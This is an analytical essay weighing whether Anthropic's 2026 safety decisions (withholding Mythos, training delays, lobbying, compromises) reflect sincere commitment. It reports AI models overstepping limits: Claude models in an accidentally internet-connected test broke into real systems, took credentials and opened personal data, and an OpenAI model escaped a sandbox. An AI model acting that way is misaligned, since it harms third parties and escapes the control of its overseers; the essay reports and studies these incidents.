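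The endorsement was useful because no other leading developer had given one, and Anthropic's support made it harder to claim that the bill was impractical. But the law required little change from Anthropic, which acknowledged that it would formalise practices the company already followed. The maximum penalty is also small for Anthropic, at $1 million per violation, an amount it earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Still, SB 53 is weak evidence that Anthropic wants laws that keep small competitors out, since its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

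Anthropic was less helpful in New York. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that the company had taken no position, but he criticised the bill as too broad and worried that large fines for technical violations could hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the bill, objected, and he had the stronger argument because it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

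Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic then welcomed it. Clark's remarks show that the company disliked the larger fines, but they don't show that it caused the reduction. Other technology companies and investors had campaigned much harder against the bill.

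"Working to weaken" fairly describes what Anthropic did to SB 1047, but it is unclear whether it also describes what the company did to the RAISE Act. The public record makes it hard to call either effort secret. Private lobbying might look worse, but only emails or testimony from legislators would show that.

Anthropic's position has also changed. In 2024 it asked California not to punish developers before harm was done or imminent, and Amodei now wants regulators to be able to block the training of a dangerous model before anyone has used it. He may have changed his mind as the models became more capable. But Anthropic was also a small company behind its rivals in 2024, and strict rules are easier to accept for a company that can afford to follow them. A bill that would bind Anthropic at real cost and had a good chance of passing would test its sincerity better than any it has supported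 so far.

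## Withheld models and delayed training

Anthropic's decisions to hold back its own models test its commitment to safety more directly than its lobbying does, because the company bears the losses itself. It gave up a lead by keeping the first Claude private in 2022, and lost sales by turning down Chinese-owned customers and the Pentagon's terms. In 2026 it also withheld a finished model, stopped some training after an accident and postponed other training. Amodei has described the losses from these steps only in general terms, so outsiders have to estimate them.

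### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not offer it to the public. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the first model that Anthropic had publicly called too risky for general release. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic restricted access and launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to "secure the world's most critical software". In June Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, which did modestly better on cybersecurity tests.

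*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes an October X post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Caution may account for less than the full four months, because Anthropic's staff got an early version only on 24 February and any developer spends some weeks testing a model before launch. If Anthropic would otherwise have released Mythos in April, its caution delayed the release by about two months.

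Anthropic probably lost little revenue by withholding Mythos, because it was already turning customers away for lack of computing capacity. Selling Mythos would have meant selling less of something else, though Mythos might have sold at a higher price.

It is easier to believe that Anthropic lost some of its lead, because by June OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. Sceptics argue that since GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe, Mythos may never have been so dangerous. That is possible, but the delay gave defenders time to repair their software, which was the purpose of the initiative.

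Anthropic's researchers could already use Mythos, and by March employees were reporting that it greatly raised their output. Anthropic therefore gave up some of its market lead while using the model to extend its research lead. If Tech Trenches is right that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, the restriction also failed to keep out everyone it was meant to.

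### The break-ins and the summer halts

Anthropic's next halt followed an accident during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner. Someone's error left the testing environment connected to the internet, against instructions. Claude models then broke into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours.

In one case, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task. It found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. It then obtained more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal data. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, which takes these details from the S-1, reports that four models escaped their tests. Anthropic had already published an account of break-ins at three organisations that summer.

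The company notified everyone affected and said it found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other. It suspended some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and is rewarded for success. Anthropic said at the end of August that these halts had lasted several weeks.

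Pausing the training presumably slowed some improvements, but the effect was too small for outsiders to detect. METR still measured a doubled pace over a period that included the pause. Suspending safety tests sacrifices little unless the company also holds back the models it can no longer test. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so any such delay was short.

The summer halts are weaker evidence of Anthropic's values than the Mythos decision, which Anthropic made without being forced by an accident. Almost any company would have stopped training after its software had broken into strangers' computers, and OpenAI also paused some training after its models attacked Hugging Face.

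### The September essay as a commitment

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit", but that this was no longer enough because AI had begun to help build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had carried out attacks that nobody had assigned to them. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved like this could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well.

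The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

- Each leading company would give embedded evaluators, outside testers with access close to an employee's, a permanent place inside it.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

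Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic adopted only the evaluators on its own. Amodei said that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The September essay therefore committed Anthropic to letting outsiders monitor its pace, but not to slowing down.

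Even the promise about evaluators has been hard to keep in full. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls it an excellent commitment but says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, because both have intellectual property to protect. METR's heavily redacted report is consistent with this claim.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting him set the remedy. Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. A company in that position could benefit from an agreed slowdown, which would tend to preserve its lead. It would benefit much less from slowing down alone, so what Anthropic did by itself is the better evidence.

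### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei published the second essay, in which he proposed a law and described what Anthropic would do without one.

| Measure | What Anthropic said | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Next frontier model | Pretraining moves from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks | Anthropic decides whether to extend it |
| New models already trained | General release paused while safeguards catch up | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out on 9 November |
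| Staff | More than 100 move from building models to safety and security, after dozens who moved earlier | About 2% of roughly 5,300 employees |
| Use of a new model to build its successors | 14-day wait after training | Safety, security and alignment research exempt |

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the decision. Scripps News adds that the company was setting up new computing systems to protect the model's weights from theft.

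Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the 100 include several senior leaders. They are a small share of the staff but a larger share of the people who can build frontier models, who are harder to replace. Amodei said the earlier group had moved indefinitely.

Most of the coverage treated the training delay as news, but Anthropic had disclosed what was almost certainly the same delay five weeks earlier. In its October S-1, it wrote that it had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. That is a safety measure, but any company would do the same for its most valuable asset. Anthropic did not give alignment as a reason until November.

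Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. The complaint is fair, but the S-1 provides some assurance because a false statement in a prospectus could expose the company to lawsuits. For that reason, the same post accepts that Anthropic probably did change its schedule.

### Fourteen days or ninety

Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, which it calls an experiment.

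If Anthropic finishes training a model on 1 March, the wait lasts until 15 March. Until then, its researchers may use the model to look for security holes or study its behaviour, but they must keep using the previous model to write code for a more capable successor. From 15 March they can use the new model for anything.

The rule slows research very little, because the previous model is still available. If the new model would make researchers 10% faster than the old one, they lose about a day and a half of work during a 14-day wait, and would lose nine days during a 90-day wait. The wait is more useful for testing, since a hidden flaw is easier to deal with before the model has helped build its successor. Two weeks is a short time for testing, given that some of the break-ins dated from April and Anthropic didn't disclose them until the summer.

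Anthropic also has to decide which research counts as safety work. Training a model to follow its users' intentions more reliably, for example, is alignment research, but it also makes the model better at almost every task, including AI research. Tech Trenches notes that, in the essay, Amodei says an evaluator could judge such cases but does not say that anyone will check whether Anthropic keeps to the 14 days. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

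How hard Anthropic will push for the longer wait is uncertain. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, the government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. An Anthropic employee said two days later that the company would revise that part, and Amodei now wants states to be free to go further than federal law. The November proposal is much stricter, but it has no bill text or sponsor yet.

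### What the delay cost

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead and its rivals did not slow down too, it gave up half its lead. It was better placed than most companies to accept this loss. After reading the S-1, thezvi thought Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model on offer and that Google's new Argon was almost certainly no match for it.

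The loss in sales is easier to estimate. If the next model would add $10 billion to $30 billion to Anthropic's annual revenue, a six-week delay would cost about $1.2 billion to $3.5 billion. The revenue range is a guess. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* reports a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October, so the loss would be roughly 1% to 4% of a year's sales at that rate. Anthropic would recover part of it by using the idle training chips to serve customers.

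The Wedbush analyst Ygal Arounian expected no "material impacts" on revenue unless Anthropic extended the delays, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). He wrote that investors already expected short delays because of Anthropic's record.

The pause in general releases may cost more, because it keeps finished models off the market. Amodei said that setbacks in launching models, both internally and to customers, had led to "costly delays". The models that METR listed as unreleased in October may be among the delayed models. But Anthropic had updated its two strongest product lines three weeks before it announced the pause, so customers had something new to buy. The cost of the pause depends mostly on how long it lasts.

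### Why the share price doesn't settle it

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November and closed at $106.45, up 15.9%, which added roughly $190 billion to the value of the existing shares. The rise does not prove that the delay cost nothing, or that Amodei announced it to please investors.

Several other things were pushing the price up. MSCI, which compiles widely used stock indexes, was adding Anthropic on 1 December, so index funds had to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the price had risen about 11% the previous Friday and more than 3% before the market opened on Monday. Investors were also expecting a cybersecurity announcement from Anthropic, according to MarketWatch. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German report for investors, notes that security companies such as Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare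 gained 10% or more the same day, and concludes that nobody can show what caused the rally. The shares kept rising and reached a high of $123.20 that Thursday, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*.

Investors had known about the training delay since October. They had the S-1 when they bought shares in the offering, so the price should already have reflected most of the delay's expected cost. The jump on 30 November could at most measure their reaction to what was new, such as the pause in releases, the 14-day wait and the proposed law.

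Even if the essay did cause the shares to rise, the delay would still cost Anthropic money. Suppose it loses the company $3 billion in sales but leads investors to think that a disastrous theft or a harsh law has become less likely. If that raises the value of a $1.2 trillion company by 1%, the shares gain $12 billion before subtracting the lost sales and $9 billion after. Anthropic would still have lost the $3 billion and part of its lead, but it would have received something worth more in return.

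The price is even weaker evidence of whether Amodei was sincere, because he had to decide before he knew how the market would react. A fall wouldn't have proved that he meant it either, since people often misjudge investors. Tech Trenches suspects a pattern because every warning from Anthropic in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. But Anthropic had so many of both that year that a warning on almost any date would have been close to one. The best commercial explanation is probably that up to 303 million restricted shares could go on sale from 15 December, and their owners would benefit from a higher price. But nobody has produced evidence that this influenced the decision, which Anthropic had made by October.

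### Whether Anthropic will slow down alone

thezvi concluded from the S-1 that pacing the frontier "is not something they will do on their own". In his reading, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but wanted everything else to apply across the industry. A month later it announced a delay, a pause in releases and a waiting period without asking any competitor to match them.

These steps contradict the strongest version of his claim, that Anthropic will do nothing alone except admit evaluators. But Anthropic disclosed the training delay in the same S-1, so it evidently saw no conflict between postponing one model and refusing to slow down in general. Amodei defined pacing in September as improving models at a lower rate, whereas the delay moves one model back by six weeks without limiting how fast Anthropic improves its models afterwards.

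If Anthropic is working at twice its old speed, as METR estimates, it makes progress in a year that would once have taken 24 months. Stopping all research for six weeks and then resuming at the same speed would reduce that to about 21 months' worth. The true reduction is smaller, because Anthropic delayed only the pretraining of one model and can keep improving its existing ones. To return to its old speed, it would have to give up half its progress every year, and it has offered nothing close to that.

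Amodei made one promise that doesn't depend on competitors. He wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would find out that he was wrong. The promise is also weaker than the old pause commitment, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

January could be a better test. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. In November it was postponing work from a strong position, for a period investors already knew about. By January a competitor may have overtaken Opus 5.5, and Anthropic would then lose customers as well as time by extending the delay.

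## The defence that the compromises were necessary

Anthropic's leaders seldom claim that the company's compromises were good in themselves. When Amodei told employees in 2025 that Anthropic would seek money from Gulf states, he called the benefit to dictators a "real downside" and said that the company would struggle to stay at the frontier otherwise. Similar reasoning can excuse almost everything that critics object to, so it helps to set out the steps separately:

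1. Companies or governments will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. A careful developer at the frontier makes AI as a whole less dangerous than it would be without one.
3. Staying at the frontier takes revenue, capital and working relations with governments.
4. Anthropic is therefore justified in making any compromise that preserves its place there.

The first two steps appear in Amodei's November essay, and much of the third appears in his memo about Gulf money. These three are factual claims, so evidence can support or undermine them. The fourth is a moral conclusion that follows only if Anthropic's place at the frontier does more good than the compromise does harm.

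### Whether others would build it anyway

Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. The US government also treats AI as a race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to TheWrap (2026). Anthropic argued in June that one company pausing alone would only change who leads, as Quartz (2026) reported.

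That is probably right about a single company, but it doesn't show that the pace is fixed. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development, according to Fortune. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he was open to coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. If developers can slow down together, the arrival date depends partly on what they, including Anthropic, choose.

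Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, rejects talk of inevitability and says people remain free to refuse the industry's vision. He is right that they are free to refuse it, but that doesn't make refusal likely.

The first premise is also easy to reuse. An early investor in Anthropic has defended his stake by saying that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so the company would have found it elsewhere. He is probably right. But an engineer can also say that someone else would have taken the job, and a chipmaker that someone else would have supplied the chips. If they all act on this reasoning, together they build something that each thinks they couldn't have prevented. The investor accepts that this is a fair criticism.

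### Which practices spread

The second premise is true only if Anthropic does more to improve its rivals' conduct than to speed them up. The table covers five practices that rivals could have copied.

| Practice | Did rivals adopt it? | Has Anthropic kept it? |
|---|---|---|
| A written policy on catastrophic risk | Yes: OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months, and 11 other companies since | Yes, without the pause commitment |
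| Embedded evaluators | OpenAI has promised them, and a voluntary White House accord recommends similar steps | Yes, with less access than an employee has |
| No use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts contain similar limits | Yes |
| Refusing Gulf state money | No | No, since 2025 |
| Training on consumers' chats only if they opt in | No | No, since 2025 |

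Rivals did not copy the two practices that most directly required giving up money or data, and Anthropic later dropped both. Five cases is a small sample, but the pattern weakens the defence. If rivals copy careful practices only when doing so means giving up little, a careful company doesn't need to make large compromises to spread them.

Even the successes have other possible explanations. The British government was asking companies for safety policies in the autumn of 2023, so some of them might have written one anyway. The pauses of 2026 are also hard to credit to Anthropic, because OpenAI revealed one first and both companies were reacting to accidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its training after one of its unreleased models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment. About two weeks later, Anthropic became the second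 leading company to reveal such a pause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic has a better claim to have influenced the discussion of a joint slowdown. In June it said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", should decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July Axios described Anthropic as alone "on an island of its own principles". By September Altman had moved towards Anthropic's position. But Siddiqui connects his shift to resignations, warnings from former researchers and break-ins by AI agents, and reported the shift the day before Amodei published his own call for a slowdown.

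Some defenders support the second premise with a different argument that doesn't depend on copying. They say that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, less worried people will build it instead, and the refusal won't delay AI for long enough to make up for that. This is plausible if worried employees can influence what their company does. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February, wrote that his team "constantly [faces] pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). The article doesn't connect the remark to any particular decision, so the remark is only weak evidence that worried employees fail to influence the company.

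Nobody has measured both sides of the second premise. METR has estimated how much faster Anthropic itself now moves, but not how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals or made them safer.

### What staying at the frontier requires

The third premise is true of money in general, because training a leading model takes billions of dollars of computing. But the public record doesn't show that Anthropic needed money from the Gulf in particular.

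Anthropic's own history is the best evidence against the claim that it needs good relations with governments. It refused a powerful government customer, the Pentagon, which excluded it in early 2026. The company still kept its place among the leading AI developers, and that November it completed the largest share offering on record. A defender could answer that losing the Pentagon might have destroyed the company in a different year, or if the courts had not blocked the wider ban.

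Some critics use the third premise to argue against the second. They say investors and computing suppliers will back only companies that pursue profit as hard as they can, so a careful developer that depends on them will end up behaving like the others. That claim is too strong as stated, because a company that cared only about profit is unlikely to have fought the Pentagon over two contract clauses. It is more believable that the need for capital gradually weakens whatever makes the company different.

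Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column, published by NDTV as *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, uses Facebook to show how this might look from outside. After Facebook listed its shares in 2012, she writes, it kept invoking its mission of "connecting people" while finding new ways to keep users scrolling. In 2013 it said a change to its news feed would show more high-quality content, but in her account the change boosted sensationalist posts. Facebook never had to abandon its mission, because its leaders could fit the mission to whatever the business needed. Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to weigh its public purpose, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace most of them, but the founders still have wide room to interpret the mission.

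### An argument that could justify anything

Olson mainly objects that keeping up with rivals "can always be used to justify the speed" of Anthropic's work. For example, if a tobacco company offered Anthropic $500 million to design advertisements that appeal to teenagers, the money would pay for computing, which would help Anthropic stay at the frontier, where it makes AI safer. A loose reading of the fourth step would therefore justify this deal and any other profitable one.

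The same argument can be made for seeking power instead of money. A former employee quoted by The Week says many of Anthropic's staff think it is "responsible" for the company "to acquire more power", because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit.

Defenders can avoid this by adding conditions. Anthropic would have to show that without the compromise it would lose its place, not just earn less, and that any less harmful option would fail. The compromise would also have to preserve the practices that make a careful developer worth having.

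The defence fails for the tobacco deal because Anthropic doesn't need the money. The case for Gulf investment was reasonable in July 2025, when the company was much smaller, but weak by 2026. The preset switch for collecting consumers' chats fails the second condition, because two equal buttons would have collected data from everyone willing to give it. Dropping the pause commitment conflicts with the third, because a willingness to stop was among the most important things Anthropic had wanted its rivals to copy. Karnofsky replies that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone worse, but this doesn't explain what would still distinguish a careful developer that won't stop either.

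With these conditions the defence is respectable, but it excuses far fewer of Anthropic's decisions.

### What the defence predicts

An argument that would hold no matter what Anthropic did gives no reason to trust the company. The limited version of the defence does lead to predictions, and some of them can be checked within a year or two.

- Anthropic should keep refusing some profitable business, including business that outsiders would never have heard about.
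- It should extend its training delay in January if its safety work is unfinished, even if a competitor has overtaken it.
- At least one large rival should adopt an expensive practice, such as waiting before it uses a new model to build the next one.
- Anthropic should undo compromises once it no longer needs them. A company with more than $100 billion in cash could go back to asking consumers for permission with no answer preselected.

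The last prediction is the most useful, because the need to compromise should be temporary. If a company gave something up because it was poor, one would expect the company to restore it after becoming rich. If it doesn't, it probably made the compromise for convenience.

Amodei has also suggested a test of speed, perhaps unintentionally. According to the Los Angeles Times, he told CNBC on the day of the listing that progress that used to move at 60 miles an hour could now move at 200, but that Anthropic might choose 90 and spend the difference on building its models properly. Taken literally, 90 is 1.5 times the old speed. METR's estimate for the period up to October was about twice the old speed, with a wide margin of error. His comparison was loose, and some of the steps he had in mind were new. But an evaluator could repeat the measurement in 2027, and a result well above 1.5 times the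 old speed would suggest that Anthropic had not slowed to the speed he described.

### What would make Anthropic stop

The defence also needs a point at which Anthropic would give up. Amodei has published a promise to stop if Anthropic came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He doesn't say what evidence would persuade him, who else would have to agree, or whether Anthropic would stop only training models or also selling its existing ones.

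His wording also oddly reverses the burden of proof Anthropic set in 2023, when it wrote that it should act as though safety might be unachievable until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Under Amodei's sentence, it continues until its leaders become convinced that safety is unachievable. They might never be, because failing to find a method doesn't prove that none exists. TheWrap reports that Evan Hubinger admitted Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and added that it was "not clearly on track" to have one. That admission calls for great caution under the 2023 rule but has no consequence under Amodei's.

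The other conditions Anthropic has published, in its scaling policy and for the January training date, apply only to delay. In June, Anthropic also said that a credible joint slowdown would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

OpenAI published a comparable statement on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier company should be willing to promise the same, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI went a little further than Amodei in suggesting how to measure progress. It wants developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds, which might be based partly on perplexity,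 a measure of how well a model predicts text. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the models. But OpenAI proposed this as a shared standard and did not say it would stop at a threshold on its own.

Anthropic could set a condition that outsiders could check. For example, evaluators could secretly train harmful goals into 20 test models, and Anthropic could promise not to build a system that could replace its research staff until its own researchers can find the goals in at least 19 of the models. The numbers are invented, and a real test would be harder to design. But optimism would not be enough to pass, and everyone would know whether Anthropic had passed.

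Some employees have set conditions for staying at Anthropic. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a defender of the company who joined in 2021, says he wrote down in advance what would make him quit and resolved not to count his pay or pledged donations as reasons to stay. His examples include a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, misleading the public about it, and abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. Mikhail Samin, a critic who has compiled a long list of assurances that he says Anthropic broke or abandoned, urges the company's staff to do much the same.

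They would probably disagree about whether anything has crossed the lines. Hatfield-Dodds has not published his full list. After Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, another participant in the discussion asked him what would count as a violation if the rewrite did not. A company that may change its policy whenever it likes can always avoid violating it. A promise to resign over violations therefore protects against carelessness and deceit, but not against a decision to abandon the policy openly.

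### How much a costly refusal proves

Economists have a standard account of when conduct reveals what words do not. In 1973 Michael Spence asked why employers would pay graduates more even if a degree taught nothing useful. Suppose graduates earn $40,000 more in total than other workers, and that a degree costs an able student $20,000 in fees and effort but costs a less able one $60,000, because they find the work much harder. Only the able student gains from the degree, so an employer can infer ability from it.

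If the degree cost both students $20,000, both would get one, and if it cost both $60,000, neither would. Either way, employers would learn nothing. A signal is therefore informative because it costs one type of sender more than the other, not merely because it is expensive.

In Anthropic's case, the two types are a company that cares about safety for its own sake and one that uses safety as marketing. Both lose the same sales when they refuse a contract, but the sincere company loses less overall because it values preventing uses of its model that it considers dangerous. Publicity, however, can offset some of the marketing company's loss too. Anthropic's objection to a potential military operation, apparently raised in private, is therefore a better signal of sincerity than a public refusal.

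A proposal that depends on others' agreement tends to be a poor signal of a company's sincerity. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said of Anthropic's June proposal for a coordinated slowdown, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Scientific American). He may be wrong about the motive, but a company that wanted to continue at full speed could safely have made the same proposal, expecting that rivals in several countries would never agree.

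Bayes' rule shows how far an act should move someone who is undecided. That person gives "sincere" and "marketing" equal chances, then asks how likely each kind of company would be to do what Anthropic did. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| What Anthropic does | Chance if sincere | Chance if marketing | New belief that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the Pentagon's terms despite an ultimatum | 60% | 15% | 80% |
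| The same refusal, if the publicity was worth a lot | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Signs an open letter along with 100 other technology companies | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Drops a safety promise that has become expensive | 50% | 90% | 36% |

In the first row, a sincere company is four times as likely to refuse as an insincere one, so a refusal moves the odds that Anthropic is sincere from even to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. An act that both kinds of company would almost certainly perform barely changes the odds, however admirable it is. TheWrap mentions a real letter of this kind, an August call to prepare for superintelligence that OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon also signed.

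The second row shows why reasonable people disagree about the Pentagon dispute. They agree about what Anthropic did but not about how tempting the refusal would have been to a cynic. New evidence can also raise or lower an estimate. Someone who moved to 80% after the refusal would fall back to 69% after seeing Anthropic drop a promise that was expensive to keep.

Later refusals should not each multiply the odds by four. If the first refusal won Anthropic good publicity, a company that treats safety as marketing would have learned that refusing helps its image, and would be more likely to refuse again. The example also allows only two types of company, when most are a mixture.

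Samin himself wants employees to ask something close to the Bayesian question, comparing how likely Anthropic's record would be if its leaders cared mainly about winning with how likely it would be if they were being truthful. But he asks this at the end of a list of bad conduct, and a reader who updates only on that list will agree with him that Anthropic is untrustworthy, whatever the rest of the record contains. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who still has much of his wealth in OpenAI shares, objected that "untrustworthy" means little without a comparison to other AI companies, and that leaders sometimes have to change their minds. Samin answered that critics should point to particular errors. That is a fair request, but his selection could mislead even if every item on the list were accurate.

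### What insiders say

Testimony from inside Anthropic suggests fairly clearly that the fears it expresses are sincere. When he resigned in September, Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press to "sound sensible", but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". If his account is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the theory that the company uses fear as marketing, since such a company would presumably sound more frightened in public than in private.

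Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors, supported Hubinger's account. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that more senior employees are generally more worried. He thought developers continue because of "a mixture of commercial incentives and a belief that they are in a race" with less responsible companies. This supports the defence by confirming that the belief is real, but it also names commercial incentives as a cause. Marks added that many staff "desperately want to slow down". Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, but he fears what recursive self-improvement might produce.

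Their fear extends beyond companies with something to sell. Fortune reports that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. When the question was specifically about losing control of AI, the figure was 10%.

Few people have followed Coxon out of the company. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that "regrettable attrition", the loss of employees Anthropic wanted to keep, was 1% over the 12 months to September, according to the company's filing. This suggests that most employees accept the company's strategy, but it doesn't show much more than that. People who reject the strategy are unlikely to apply, Anthropic decides which departures it regrets, and someone who left before the listing could have given up a large sum in unvested shares.

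Outsiders who used to be sympathetic have been harsher. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had tried to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially" and remained true to its vision. This doesn't answer the charge, because a careful company could still be the most likely to cause a catastrophe if it was far enough ahead to reach the dangerous systems first. Adler is reporting the opinions of unnamed people, though, so his remark shows that the split exists but not that those researchers are right.

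Hatfield-Dodds gives the most direct defence from inside Anthropic. Replying to a long critique that covered similar ground to Samin's, he said that many of its factual claims were wrong, that he knew a good deal of non-public information, and that he would have quit years earlier if he had agreed with it. His stated willingness to quit is a reason to take him seriously. But nobody outside can weigh information he cannot share, and his opponents could reply that Coxon also saw the company from inside and left.

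### Sincere people and bad results

The accusation that Anthropic's warnings are a sales technique comes largely from people who want AI to advance faster. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic was frightening governments into writing rules in its favour. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on long experience of judging corporate claims and concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The later testimony of Coxon, Hubinger and Marks supports his conclusion.

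That answers Sacks, but not the critics who worry about extinction, because most of them never doubted that Anthropic's fear was sincere. In the same article, the commentator Liron Shapira grants that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned, and thinks this makes matters worse. He argues that if people who take the danger seriously build AI anyway, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who debated him, thinks Anthropic is well placed to work on safety, but even he would prefer that nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

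A company's motives don't always predict the results of its actions. A cynical company might publish a method for catching deceptive models only to impress its customers, but rivals that adopted the method would still have safer models. A company that sincerely cared about safety might build a lead that frightened its rivals into cutting their tests short.

Sincere belief can even prolong a mistake. A company that raced only for profit would stop when racing became unprofitable, while one that believed it was protecting humanity might continue at a loss. According to NDTV, former Anthropic employees told Olson that it was difficult to contradict the company's prevailing view on existential risk when talking to colleagues. If so, agreement among the staff is poor evidence that the strategy works, although it is good evidence that they believe in it.

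Evidence about results has to come from elsewhere. For instance, Amodei says that delaying the next model helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. That number is a poor measure of the benefit unless the severity of the issues is also known. But fixing them made the company's models harder to steal, and would have done so even if he had ordered the delay to please investors.
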